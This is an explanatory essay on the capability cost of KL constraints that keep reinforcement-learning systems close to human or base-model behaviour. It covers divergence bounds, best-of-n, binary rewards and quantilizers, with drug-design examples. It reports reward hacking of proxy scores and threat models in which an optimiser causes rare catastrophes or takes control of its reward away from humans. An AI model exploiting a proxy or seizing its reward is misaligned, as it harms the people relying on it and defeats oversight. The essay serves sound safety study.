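# The capability cost of keeping an AI system close to human behaviour with a KL constraint

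## What does it mean to keep an AI system close to human behaviour?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring the results of its actions and making high-scoring actions more likely. The score is called the reward. A KL constraint limits how far this training can move the system from a reference pattern of behaviour, which usually comes from humans. "KL" stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Developers of language models use KL constraints to keep a model's output sensible during training. Some safety researchers also see them as a way to stop a far more capable system from doing something catastrophic that no human would do. The same constraint may also hold the system near human levels of skill, and the capability cost is the skill it would otherwise have gained.

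### An example from drug design

*Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system, built at AstraZeneca, that proposes new drug molecules. The system is a neural network that writes a molecule as a string of characters in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures. At each point in the string, the network assigns a probability to every possible next character. A rule like this, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, is called a policy.

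The team made the first version of the policy by imitation, training the network to predict the next character in 1.5 million molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of compounds that chemists have reported. Those chemists are the demonstrators, the people whose recorded behaviour the system learns from. The network learned what chemists' molecules tend to look like and did not simply copy them. Of the strings it wrote, 94 per cent were valid molecules, and 90 per cent of those were not in the training data. Imitation is useful when nobody can write the goal down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

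But a network that reproduces chemists' habits won't necessarily propose molecules that act on a given target. Only about 3 per cent of its output was predicted to be active against DRD2, a dopamine receptor. To raise that share, the team rewarded molecules that a classifier predicted would be active against the receptor. The classifier's score is a proxy reward because it only approximates what the company wants, which is a drug that works. The team then trained a copy of the network to score well while keeping it close to the original, which stayed fixed as the anchor. The share of predicted actives rose from 3 to 97 per cent, and the chance of producing one of the known actives that the team had kept out of the classifier's training data rose about 250-fold. An anchored policy can therefore do much better than its anchor, at least on a task like this one.

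### Measuring the distance

Write π for the new policy and π₀ for the anchor. The KL divergence of the new policy from the anchor is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the actions the new policy takes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes each action than the reference policy does. It is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For a string of characters, the total divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step.

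Take a policy with two actions: propose a molecule with a familiar skeleton, or propose one with an exotic skeleton. The anchor goes for the familiar option 99 per cent of the time and the exotic one 1 per cent. The new policy splits them evenly. Its divergence from the anchor is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) = −0.34 + 1.96 ≈ 1.61 nats.

The exotic action accounts for all of the KL divergence. If the anchor proposed exotic molecules one time in a million, the same even split would have a divergence of 6.2 nats. If the anchor never proposed them, the formula would divide by zero and the divergence would be infinite, so no finite KL limit permits a policy that ever takes that action. As long as the anchor's probability stays above zero, the divergence grows slowly as that probability shrinks. For a policy that always takes the exotic action, the divergence is 4.6 nats when the anchor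 takes it one time in a hundred and 13.8 nats when the anchor takes it one time in a million. Each further tenfold drop in the anchor's probability adds 2.3 nats.

The order of the two policies matters greatly. KL(anchor || new) averages over the anchor's actions, and for the even split it comes to 0.64 nats when the exotic action has a 1 per cent chance under the anchor, 0.69 when the chance is one in a million, and still 0.69 when it is zero. This version penalises the new policy for dropping the anchor's habits but barely penalises it for adding new ones. It is the usual objective for imitation. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026), a robotics paper, describes training as minimising KL(expert || policy), which amounts to maximising the probability that the policy gives to the recorded actions.

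For safety, the other order is the cautious one. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains that it keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely when they are unlikely under the anchor. The paper contrasts KL with total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. The even split's total variation distance from the anchor is 0.49 when the anchor gives the exotic action a 1 per cent chance and 0.50 when it gives it none, so this measure barely distinguishes a rare action from one the anchor never takes.

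### The penalty and its solution

Developers usually apply the constraint as a penalty. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where r is the proxy reward and β, the penalty strength, is the amount of reward the optimiser loses for each nat of divergence. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the best policy in a few lines. Multiply each of the anchor's probabilities by exp(r/β), and divide by their total, Z, so that they again add up to one:

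$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

Substituting this back turns the objective into β ln Z − β KL(π || π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the solution.

In the two-action case, suppose the familiar molecule earns a reward of 0 and the exotic one earns a reward of 1. The anchor still proposes the exotic molecule 1 per cent of the time.

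| β | Multiplier on the exotic action | Its new probability | KL from the anchor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.56 |

An action with zero probability under the anchor stays at zero in every row, since no multiplier can rescue it.

The alternative is to set a KL budget, maximising the expected reward subject to a cap on the total divergence. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) presents the cap and the penalty as two ways to implement the same regularisation. The last column of the table converts between them. For example, a budget of 2.09 nats gives the same policy as β = 0.2. In real training the two can behave differently. Cohen and colleagues had trouble tuning a fixed penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) when they fine-tuned a language model. Once the model found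 a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty heavy enough to prevent this kept the model from learning at all. They switched to a budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation.

The drug-design network has the same solution in logarithmic form. Its training target is the anchor's log-probability for a molecule plus σ times the molecule's score, with σ in place of 1/β. One of the team's tests shows how the anchor can work against a high-scoring answer. They rewarded similarity to celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug, so that the best possible answer was celecoxib itself. Then they removed celecoxib and 1,804 of its close relatives from the imitation data and trained a new anchor. The log-probability of celecoxib dropped from −12.7 to −19.2, which made it about 700 times less likely.

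The optimised network still found celecoxib, but it needed 400 training steps, compared with 100 for the earlier network, and after 1,000 steps celecoxib made up only a third of its output. Another third was a variant without one methyl group, which scored lower (0.74 against 1) but was about 55 times more likely under the anchor. The formula predicts this even split because the variant's higher likelihood offsets its lower score. With σ at 15, celecoxib comes to −19.2 + 15 = −4.2 and the variant to −15.2 + 11.1 = −4.1. In a milder version of the task, which asked only for moderate similarity, Olivecrona and colleagues made up the shortfall by raising σ from 12 to 15, which loosened the constraint keeping the network close to the anchor.

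### Why designers add the penalty

The KL constraint matters mainly because proxy rewards are wrong somewhere. Training reinforces behaviour whose reward is too high just as it reinforces real success, so hard optimisation tends to end up where the reward is wrong. If the reward captured exactly what the designers want, the constraint would do little except steady the training.

The clearest example is a toy task from the same 2017 work. A molecule scored 1 if it was valid and free of sulphur, and −1 if it contained sulphur. Without an anchor, the network soon wrote strings made up mostly of the letter C, which represent long carbon chains that are valid and sulphur-free but useless. With the anchor, the network avoided sulphur just as often, 98 per cent of the time, and its molecules had nearly the same average weight and number of rings as the chemists'. The anchor did not lower the score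 here. When the team added only the anchor's log-probability to the reward, without the rest of the KL term, the network produced small, simplistic molecules. The full divergence also includes the new policy's own log-probabilities, which penalise it for collapsing onto a few safe answers.

Later scoring models are more elaborate and fail in less obvious ways. In *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (2025), Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues optimised three predicted properties of a cancer drug at once. When they didn't limit how far the molecules could move from the scoring models' training data, the predicted values rose while the molecules drifted far from any known inhibitor of the target. In materials science, the policy in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) moved into a narrow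 family of lithium-oxygen compounds that looked extraordinarily stable only because of an artefact in the energy model. For language models, Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches badly wrong answers.

An anchor reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (Medina and Janet, 2026) studies REINVENT4, a current AstraZeneca system that uses the same anchored target. The system's scoring models become unreliable far from their training data, and the anchor alone does not keep the search where they are reliable. Accounting for the scoring models' uncertainty during training raised the rate of true hits from 0.5 to 0.75.

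### Three anchors that are easy to confuse

Ideally, a safety argument would use actual humans as the reference. Cohen and colleagues call this reference the trusted policy and suggest randomly sampled humans as an example, trusted only to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue. But the formula needs a probability for every action, and these probabilities aren't directly available for people. Even research with a human operator available has to use a model of the operator. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), on robot learning, limits the KL divergence from a human reference policy in every state, and its analysis represents the human as a simple bell-shaped distribution over movements.

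A base model is such a stand-in on a large scale. It is a language model trained only to predict text, most of it written by people, before any reinforcement learning. Closeness to the base model does not guarantee closeness to the people. Suppose that chemists never propose a certain nerve agent, but a model of the chemists proposes it with probability one in a thousand because the data do not quite rule it out. The model is an excellent imitation, with KL(chemists || model) at 0.001 nats. A new policy identical to the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the chemists. Cohen and colleagues proved that a capable optimiser can exploit gaps of this kind, and their fine-tuned language model showed a mild form of the same behaviour.

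Commercial developers mostly use neither of these. According to Lambert, the reference for the penalty is most often the instruction-tuned model, which has already been trained to follow requests, and sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. Such a model reflects its developers' choices as well as human writing, so a policy can stay within a fraction of a nat of it and still be some way from how people write. If developers reset the reference to the latest checkpoint after every round, many small divergences can also add up to a large one. A low KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which reference was used.

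### What the constraint gives up

As β grows, the new policy converges on its anchor, until only imitation is left. Rohin Shah, the main author of a series of essays on value learning, illustrated the problem with the board game Go. An agent trained to imitate the games of Lee Sedol, the Korean champion, will play like Lee Sedol. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself with victory as its reward, would beat that agent easily. Shah's alternative was value learning, which *Ambitious Value Learning* (Garriga Alonso, 2019) describes as an attempt to learn or write down all of human values and then have an AI maximise them. Applied to Lee Sedol's games, value learning would ideally recover the reward "1 for a win, 0 for a loss", which an optimiser could then maximise. That reward is easy to state in Go, but outside games an inferred reward is another proxy, with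 errors that the optimiser can exploit.

A common view in machine learning is that imitation cannot outperform the demonstrator. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) states this without qualification as a limit of the method. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction, and explain why they think each one fails. If both views are right, pure imitation is fairly safe but no better than its demonstrators. A KL-constrained optimiser gives up some of that safety to outperform them.

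Cohen and colleagues recommend constraining the system to a more cautious imitator, one that asks a human for help when it is unsure what the demonstrator would do. If the demonstrators never attempt some act, this constraint could in theory keep even a superhuman planner from attempting it. One limitation they list is that any KL penalty strong enough to rule out radically inhuman behaviour "could limit the potential of superhuman intelligence". They write that they have "no roadmap to A+ performance", only one to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

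Some of this loss is deliberate. Cohen and colleagues argue that when the reward is only a proxy, a near-perfect score is a bad sign, since the surest way to keep the reward high forever may be to take control of it away from humans. A safety constraint must therefore at least prevent near-maximal reward. The rest of the loss is less welcome, because the KL term depends only on the two policies' probabilities. It penalises a brilliant molecule that no chemist would have thought of exactly as much as a worthless one that is equally improbable. Cohen and colleagues give no figure for how far a system could surpass its demonstrators under a KL limit tight enough to be safe.

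## How far can an optimiser exceed its demonstrators on a fixed KL budget?

How far an optimiser can exceed its demonstrators depends on the size of the KL budget and how widely the anchor's own scores vary. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimised language models against a learned proxy reward. The proxy reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so quadrupling the budget only doubled the gain. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proved that, for a broad class of rewards, the gain has an upper bound proportional to the square root of the divergence.

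### The square-root bound

The proof needs only the penalised objective and one assumption about the anchor. For any policy π, the objective equals β ln Z − β KL(π || π*), and the second term can only lower it. Z is the anchor's average of exp(r/β). So for every policy and every β,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\;\le\;\beta\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

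Write m for the anchor's average reward and G for the gain, the new policy's average minus m. Subtracting m from both sides and moving the KL term to the right gives

$$G\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}+\beta\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{(r-m)/\beta}\right]$$

The assumption is that the anchor's rewards have Gaussian-like tails with spread σ. Roughly, extreme scores are no more common than on a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Formally, the logarithm above is at most σ²/(2β²) for every β, which leaves

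$$G\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

Since this holds for every β, it holds for the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, β = σ/√(2·KL). The two terms are then equal, and they add up to

$$G\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

The bound holds however the new policy was found, whether by reinforcement learning, by picking the best of many samples, or by a method that nobody has invented yet. Mroueh writes that the barrier "can not be broken with a better algorithm". Even a vastly more intelligent optimiser is subject to the same bound if it has the same anchor and the same KL budget. The bound also applies when the reward is the true goal that nobody knows how to write down, provided that its tails under the anchor are Gaussian-like.

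If the reward has a fixed range, the bound needs no assumption about tails. For scores between 0 and R, the gain is at most R√(KL/2) (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*). On a test marked out of 100, a KL budget of half a nat can raise the average by at most 50 marks. At 2 nats the limit is 100 marks, which is the full range of the test, so the bound is useful only for small budgets.

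### When the scores follow a bell curve

If the anchor's scores follow an exact bell curve, the best policy reaches the bound. Multiplying a bell curve by exp(r/β) produces another bell curve of the same width, with its centre moved up by σ²/β. The KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². Hence

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}$$

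and G is exactly σ√(2·KL). Halving β doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence.

| β | KL (nats) | Gain | How often the anchor beats the new average |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.5 | 1σ | 1 in 6 |
| σ/2 | 2 | 2σ | 1 in 44 |
| σ/4 | 8 | 4σ | 1 in 32,000 |
| σ/10 | 50 | 10σ | 1 in 10²³ |

The second σ of improvement requires 1.5 nats, and the tenth requires 9.5. At the optimum, the penalty strength β equals the improvement gained per additional nat, so if β is σ/10, one more nat would add only about a tenth of a σ.

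Suppose that a drug-design network's molecules need an average concentration of 10 micromolar to block their target, and that one σ is a tenfold change in potency. With a budget of 8 nats, the optimised network's average molecule is ten thousand times more potent and works at 1 nanomolar, which is good for a drug. With 50 nats, the formula gives 1 femtomolar, far beyond ordinary drugs. Real molecules would fall short of that, because scores rarely follow a bell curve that far from the average.

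If the anchor's scores follow a bell curve, the budgets that Cohen and colleagues used, 10 and 20 nats for a whole conversation, would let an optimiser raise its average score by up to 4.5σ and 6.3σ. Without optimisation, the anchor would beat the lower of those averages about four times in a million and the higher about once in eight billion. By this measure, even a fairly tight KL budget allows results that the demonstrators would almost never achieve.

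### Fatter tails

The ceiling rises if the anchor produces extreme scores more often than a bell curve would. Mroueh treats a class of distributions called sub-gamma, whose tails lie between those of a bell curve and those of an exponential distribution. For these, the bound becomes

$$G\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}+c\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where c measures how fat the upper tail is. At large budgets the added term dominates, and the gain can grow in proportion to the divergence.

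The same KL budget allows a much larger gain if the demonstrators' scores follow an exponential distribution instead of a bell curve, because each further σ is then only 2.7 times rarer than the last. The best policy's scores are also exponential, with a higher average, and its divergence in nats is G/σ − ln(1 + G/σ), where G is the gain in average score. A budget of 2 nats allows a gain of 3.5σ, 8 nats allows 10.4σ and 50 nats allows 54σ, compared with 2σ, 4σ and 10σ on the bell curve. If β is no larger than σ, the penalty no longer limits the optimiser. The multiplier exp(r/β) then grows at least as fast as the probabilities shrink, so Z is infinite and the optimiser can always do better by moving further from the demonstrators.

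To raise the ceiling without a larger KL budget, a developer therefore has to change the reference model, and Mroueh suggests one whose rewards have fatter tails. Such a model would occasionally do something brilliant, which the optimiser could then make common. This helps only if the high scores reflect good behaviour, since errors in a proxy reward can have fat tails too.

### Best-of-n

The simplest way to spend a KL budget requires no training. Best-of-n draws n samples from the anchor and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its divergence from the anchor has a well-known formula:

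$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the anchor can be derived by ranking each output by u, the fraction of the anchor's outputs that score below it. For a single sample, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density under best-of-n sampling. This equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

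Taking the best of 100 samples gives a divergence of 3.6 nats, at which the square-root bound caps the gain at 2.69σ. If scores follow a bell curve, the average gain is 2.51σ. With 10,000 samples, the divergence is 8.2 nats, the cap is 4.05σ and the average gain is 3.85σ. Best-of-n thus comes within about 7 per cent of the cap in both cases, but taking a hundred times as many samples adds only 1.3σ. Using all of a 50-nat budget this way would take about 10²² samples.

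The best-of-n KL formula is exact only if the reward varies continuously and no two outputs tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that in general it is an upper bound, although many earlier papers had treated it as exact. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can at most choose the good output every time, so its KL divergence is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n. The formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing with n. It is nearly exact when every output is rare. If no output has a probability above one in ten billion, the error at n = 10,000 is at most 0.02 nats. Long replies from a language model usually meet such a condition, but one-word answers do not.

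Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n beats a fresh sample from the anchor at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 99 per cent for n = 100. A system can therefore beat its anchor in nearly every comparison while being only 2.5σ better, so win rates are a poor measure of how far it exceeds the anchor.

Reinforcement learning can in principle do at least as well as best-of-n at any divergence, because the policy π* is optimal. In practice it can do worse. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning gained less reward per nat than best-of-n did.

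### Tasks with only success or failure

A proof is valid or it isn't, and a program passes its tests or fails them. For such tasks the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the anchor's spread reduces to a single number, its success rate p. The formula for π* then multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β):

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{1/\beta}$$

If humans, and an anchor that matches them exactly, succeed one time in a million, the results are as follows.

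| β | Multiplier on the odds | New success rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.07 | 1.6 million | 62% | 7.8 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% | 13.8 |

Success reaches 50 per cent when β is about 1/ln(1/p), here 0.072, and changes abruptly around that point. The policy is nearly useless at a modestly higher β and nearly perfect at a modestly lower one. For a task at which humans succeed once in 10¹² attempts, the 50 per cent point is 0.036, so a policy with β at 0.05 would still fail more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

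The same β therefore has very different effects on different tasks. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that a 90 per cent success rate requires a β of 0.45 if the anchor already succeeds half the time, 0.23 if it succeeds one time in ten, and 0.062 for the one-in-a-million task. Dymetman suggests that developers choose a target success rate and work out β from it.

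Published values of β can also mislead because GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train R1, divides the reward by its standard deviation before optimising. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that this greatly increases the boost for rare successes. With an anchor that succeeds 1 per cent of the time and β at 1, an idealised first round of GRPO multiplies the odds of success by about 23,000, compared with 2.7 without the division. A β that looks strict in a GRPO paper may therefore constrain the policy only weakly.

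The square-root bound also applies to these tasks, but its σ is no longer the ordinary standard deviation. For the one-in-a-million task, the standard deviation is 0.001, which would cap the gain from 13.8 nats at half a percentage point, yet the gain in the table is nearly 100 points. The standard deviation fails here because a success lies a thousand standard deviations above the average, so the tails are much fatter than those of a bell curve with the same standard deviation. The smallest σ that satisfies the proof's assumption is about 0.19, which allows a gain of up to 100 points. Estimating σ from the variation in ordinary outputs would therefore badly underestimate what the optimiser could do.

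No value of β helps if p is exactly zero, as it may be for human demonstrators at some tasks. A language model's p is seldom exactly zero, because the model usually gives every string of text some tiny probability, but training can reinforce a success only after sampling one. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) shows that finding a success takes on the order of 1/p samples. For the one-in-a-million task, about three million attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. For a policy that always succeeds, making the solution a million times rarer adds only 13.8 nats to the divergence, but finding that solution takes a million times as many samples. On hard tasks that give no partial credit, the search may fail long before the KL budget runs out.

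### The limit of a vanishing penalty

As β goes to zero, the success rate approaches 100 per cent. Many policies succeed every time, including one that always repeats a single correct answer. Dymetman proves that the penalised optimum approaches the anchor conditioned on success, which is the policy you get by sampling the anchor, discarding every failure and keeping the successes in their original proportions. Of all the policies that never fail, it is the closest to the anchor, at a divergence of ln(1/p).

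This optimum contains no solution that the anchor lacked. A 0-or-1 reward multiplies the probability of every success by the same factor, so the optimum also does not favour better solutions. If the anchor's usual proof of a theorem is a thousand times more likely than an elegant one, that ratio stays the same. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes the optimum as a filter and points out that the proportions among accepted answers stay fixed at every β, not only in the limit. That could explain why a base model allowed many attempts sometimes solves as many problems as its trained version.

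An optimiser within this limit can still be superhuman, because it makes the anchor's rare successes reliable. For example, a system that proves a hard theorem every time can do something that a person who succeeds once in a million attempts practically cannot. How impressive the optimiser's results are therefore depends on what the anchor occasionally gets right.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a penalty that avoids part of the capability loss. Under the ordinary KL penalty, the optimal policy always has some chance of failure if the anchor is imperfect. The new penalty applies only to changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers, so the policy can raise its total probability of being correct without penalty. Its ideal optimum succeeds every time at any β and keeps the anchor's mix of solutions.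 But the penalty would not restrain a policy whose only way to satisfy the checker was something the anchor almost never does, which is when a safety constraint matters most.

Training does not always produce the ideal filter. Dymetman optimised a small model over 27 three-symbol sequences, nine of them valid. The anchor produced a valid sequence about 35 per cent of the time. The model could not represent the filter because it chose each symbol based only on the previous one, while validity depended on the first and last symbols. At β = 0.1, it put 97 per cent of its probability on one sequence. The six valid sequences to which it gave the least probability would have made up about half of the filter's output.

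Training can also do better than the filter. Li and colleagues trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each problem as well as the right one. Before training, the wrong answer accounted for 12.8 per cent of the accepted probability, averaged over problems. A perfect filter would preserve that share and reach about 87 per cent accuracy. When the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, ordinary training cut the share to 2.5 per cent and reached 97 per cent accuracy. The problems share the network's weights, so when the checker rejected an answer to one problem, training also made that answer less likely on the others. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer to all 64 problems, this correction disappeared and accuracy reached only 84 per cent. The formula for the optimum assumes that training can adjust each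 answer separately, but in a real network, training on one problem also changes the answers to others.

### How rare is a superhuman result?

The bound on improvement is proportional to the spread of the anchor's scores, so the choice of demonstrators affects how far an optimiser can improve on a given budget. Suppose one anchor imitates the general population, with an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and another imitates experts, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a budget of 2 nats can raise the population anchor's average to 2 and the expert anchor's to 3. At 8 nats both can reach 4, and at 50 nats the population anchor can reach 10 but the expert anchor only 7. The expert anchor is therefore better for budgets below 8 nats, but worse for larger ones because expert scores vary less.

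For all-or-nothing tasks, the same budgets of 10 and 20 nats give these best possible success rates:

| Anchor's success rate | Nats needed for certain success | Best rate with 10 nats | Best rate with 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁶ | 13.8 | 76% | 100% |
| 1 in 10¹² | 27.6 | 39% | 74% |
| 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 230 | 4.4% | 8.8% |

The rates in the bottom row are surprisingly high because the budget limits an average, so the policy can behave exactly like its anchor most of the time and use the whole budget on an occasional success. Even so, with 20 nats the policy can achieve one superhuman feat routinely but another in only one attempt out of ten.

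Nobody can measure these success rates from the demonstrations. If humans have never achieved a result, we can infer from the records only that it is rare, and its probability could be one in a million or one in 10¹⁰⁰. Estimating that probability means extrapolating from ordinary performance, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. Raising the average score by 6σ takes 18 nats if the anchor's scores follow a normal distribution and about 4 nats if they follow an exponential distribution.

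## Why does a looser constraint raise both skill and danger?

KL divergence depends only on how probable actions are, so a constraint loose enough to let an optimiser make a rare success common may also let it make a rare catastrophe common. Real anchors are learned and imperfect, but even if the anchor were a perfectly known human policy that deserved trust, the danger would depend on whether the constraint limits each action separately or only the average.

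### Quantilizers

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the anchor's actions, ranked by proxy reward. With q at 0.1, it picks from the best-scoring tenth of what a human might do. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea in 2015 as a safer alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI system meant to cure cancer, which could lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness. Humans would hardly ever do that, so a quantilizer is unlikely to do it either, however high that action scores.

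The quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the anchor's probability and scales up what remains by 1/q, so that the probabilities again add up to one. No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier:

$$Q(a)\;\le\;\frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}$$

Multiplying both sides by the harm each action does and summing over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the anchor's, or 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. The quantilizer makes every action it keeps 1/q times as likely, so the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio, is ln(1/q), or 2.3 nats for q = 0.1 and 4.6 nats for q = 0.01.

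Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same guarantee scores better. All the harm might lie in a single action, so a policy that limits every possible harm to 1/q times the anchor's level must obey the cap on every action. The highest-scoring policy within that cap gives the best actions as much probability as the cap allows and the rest none. One commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers on the forum LessWrong, thinks this theorem is the important part of the work, since developers of language models already penalise divergence from a base policy. The commenter thinks quantilizers suit a developer who has a policy known to be safe but knows nothing about the possible harms.

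The same commenter explains that a quantilizer can be built today by sampling from the safe policy, using a reward model to estimate the score that marks the top fraction q, and rejecting everything below that score. Best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n samples, is nearly as good. It makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the safe policy, so best-of-100 has the same hundredfold cap as a quantilizer with q at 0.01. If the safe policy's scores follow a bell curve, the average gain is 2.67σ for the quantilizer and 2.51σ for best-of-100.

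### How much harm one nat allows

Suppose humans cause a certain catastrophe one time in a million. A quantilizer with a divergence of 1 nat has q = 1/e, or about 0.37, so it causes the catastrophe at most 2.7 times in a million.

An ordinary KL budget of 1 nat allows far more. In the worst case, the catastrophe is the only thing that earns a reward. The optimiser's best policy is then to cause it with some probability α and otherwise to behave exactly like the anchor. With p for the anchor's probability of the catastrophe, the divergence is

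$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{p}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}$$

With p at one in a million and α at 0.095, this comes to 1.09 − 0.09 = 1.00 nats. The optimiser can therefore cause the catastrophe 9.5 per cent of the time, about 95,000 times as often as humans do. The log ratio for the catastrophe is 11.5 nats, but the budget limits only the average log ratio.

Some rewards make this problem much worse. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when a proxy reward has heavy tails, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Heavy tails mean that extreme scores become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Suppose the anchor's score exceeds t with probability 1/t², so that it exceeds 1,000 one time in a million. A policy that scores above 1,000 one time in a hundred gets at least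 10 points of average reward from those scores, at a divergence of 0.08 nats. A policy that instead scores above a million one time in 100,000 also gets at least 10 points from those scores, but at a divergence of only 0.00015 nats.

If the heavy tail comes from errors in the proxy, such a policy can score very highly on the proxy while doing no more good than the anchor. A quantilizer has a related problem when the errors are independent of the true value and have much heavier tails, because nearly all of the highest scores then come from errors. As q shrinks, the true value of the quantilizer's actions falls back to the anchor's average, though the cap still limits the harm.

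Language reward models don't seem to have this problem so far. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open models and found mostly bell-shaped distributions. They also searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B, would score unusually highly. If a policy wrote their highest-scoring text 1 per cent of the time, it would diverge by 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. But they warn that heavy tails are common in the real world, so future rewards may have them.

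The quantilizer's cap also reduces skill. On a bell curve, a quantilizer with a divergence of 1 nat gains 1.02σ, compared with 1.41σ for the best policy with an average budget of 1 nat. The difference is much larger for all-or-nothing tasks. On the one-in-a-million task, an average budget of 10 nats allows a 76 per cent success rate, but a quantilizer with the same divergence reaches only 2.2 per cent. An average budget lets the optimiser concentrate its divergence on one rare action, which could be a useful proof or a dangerous catastrophe.

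### Limiting the reward

A KL penalty can provide the same kind of cap if the reward has a fixed range. The penalised optimum multiplies each of the anchor's probabilities by exp(r/β)/Z. When rewards lie between 0 and R, exp(r/β) is at most exp(R/β), and Z is at least 1 because it is an average of numbers that are all at least 1. Hence

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\;\le\;e^{R/\beta}$$

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) includes a general proof of bounds like this one. For expected harm, the penalised policy has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = exp(−R/β). A one-in-a-million catastrophe happens at most 2.7 times in a million if β equals R, but this limit rises to 2.2 per cent of the time if β is a tenth of R.

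A small measured divergence can hide a large increase in the probability of a rare action. On the same one-in-a-million task, the optimum at β = 0.1 has a divergence of only 0.19 nats, yet it makes success about 22,000 times as likely, much as a quantilizer with a divergence of 10 nats would. A developer can instead use R/β to work out how much more likely the worst action could become.

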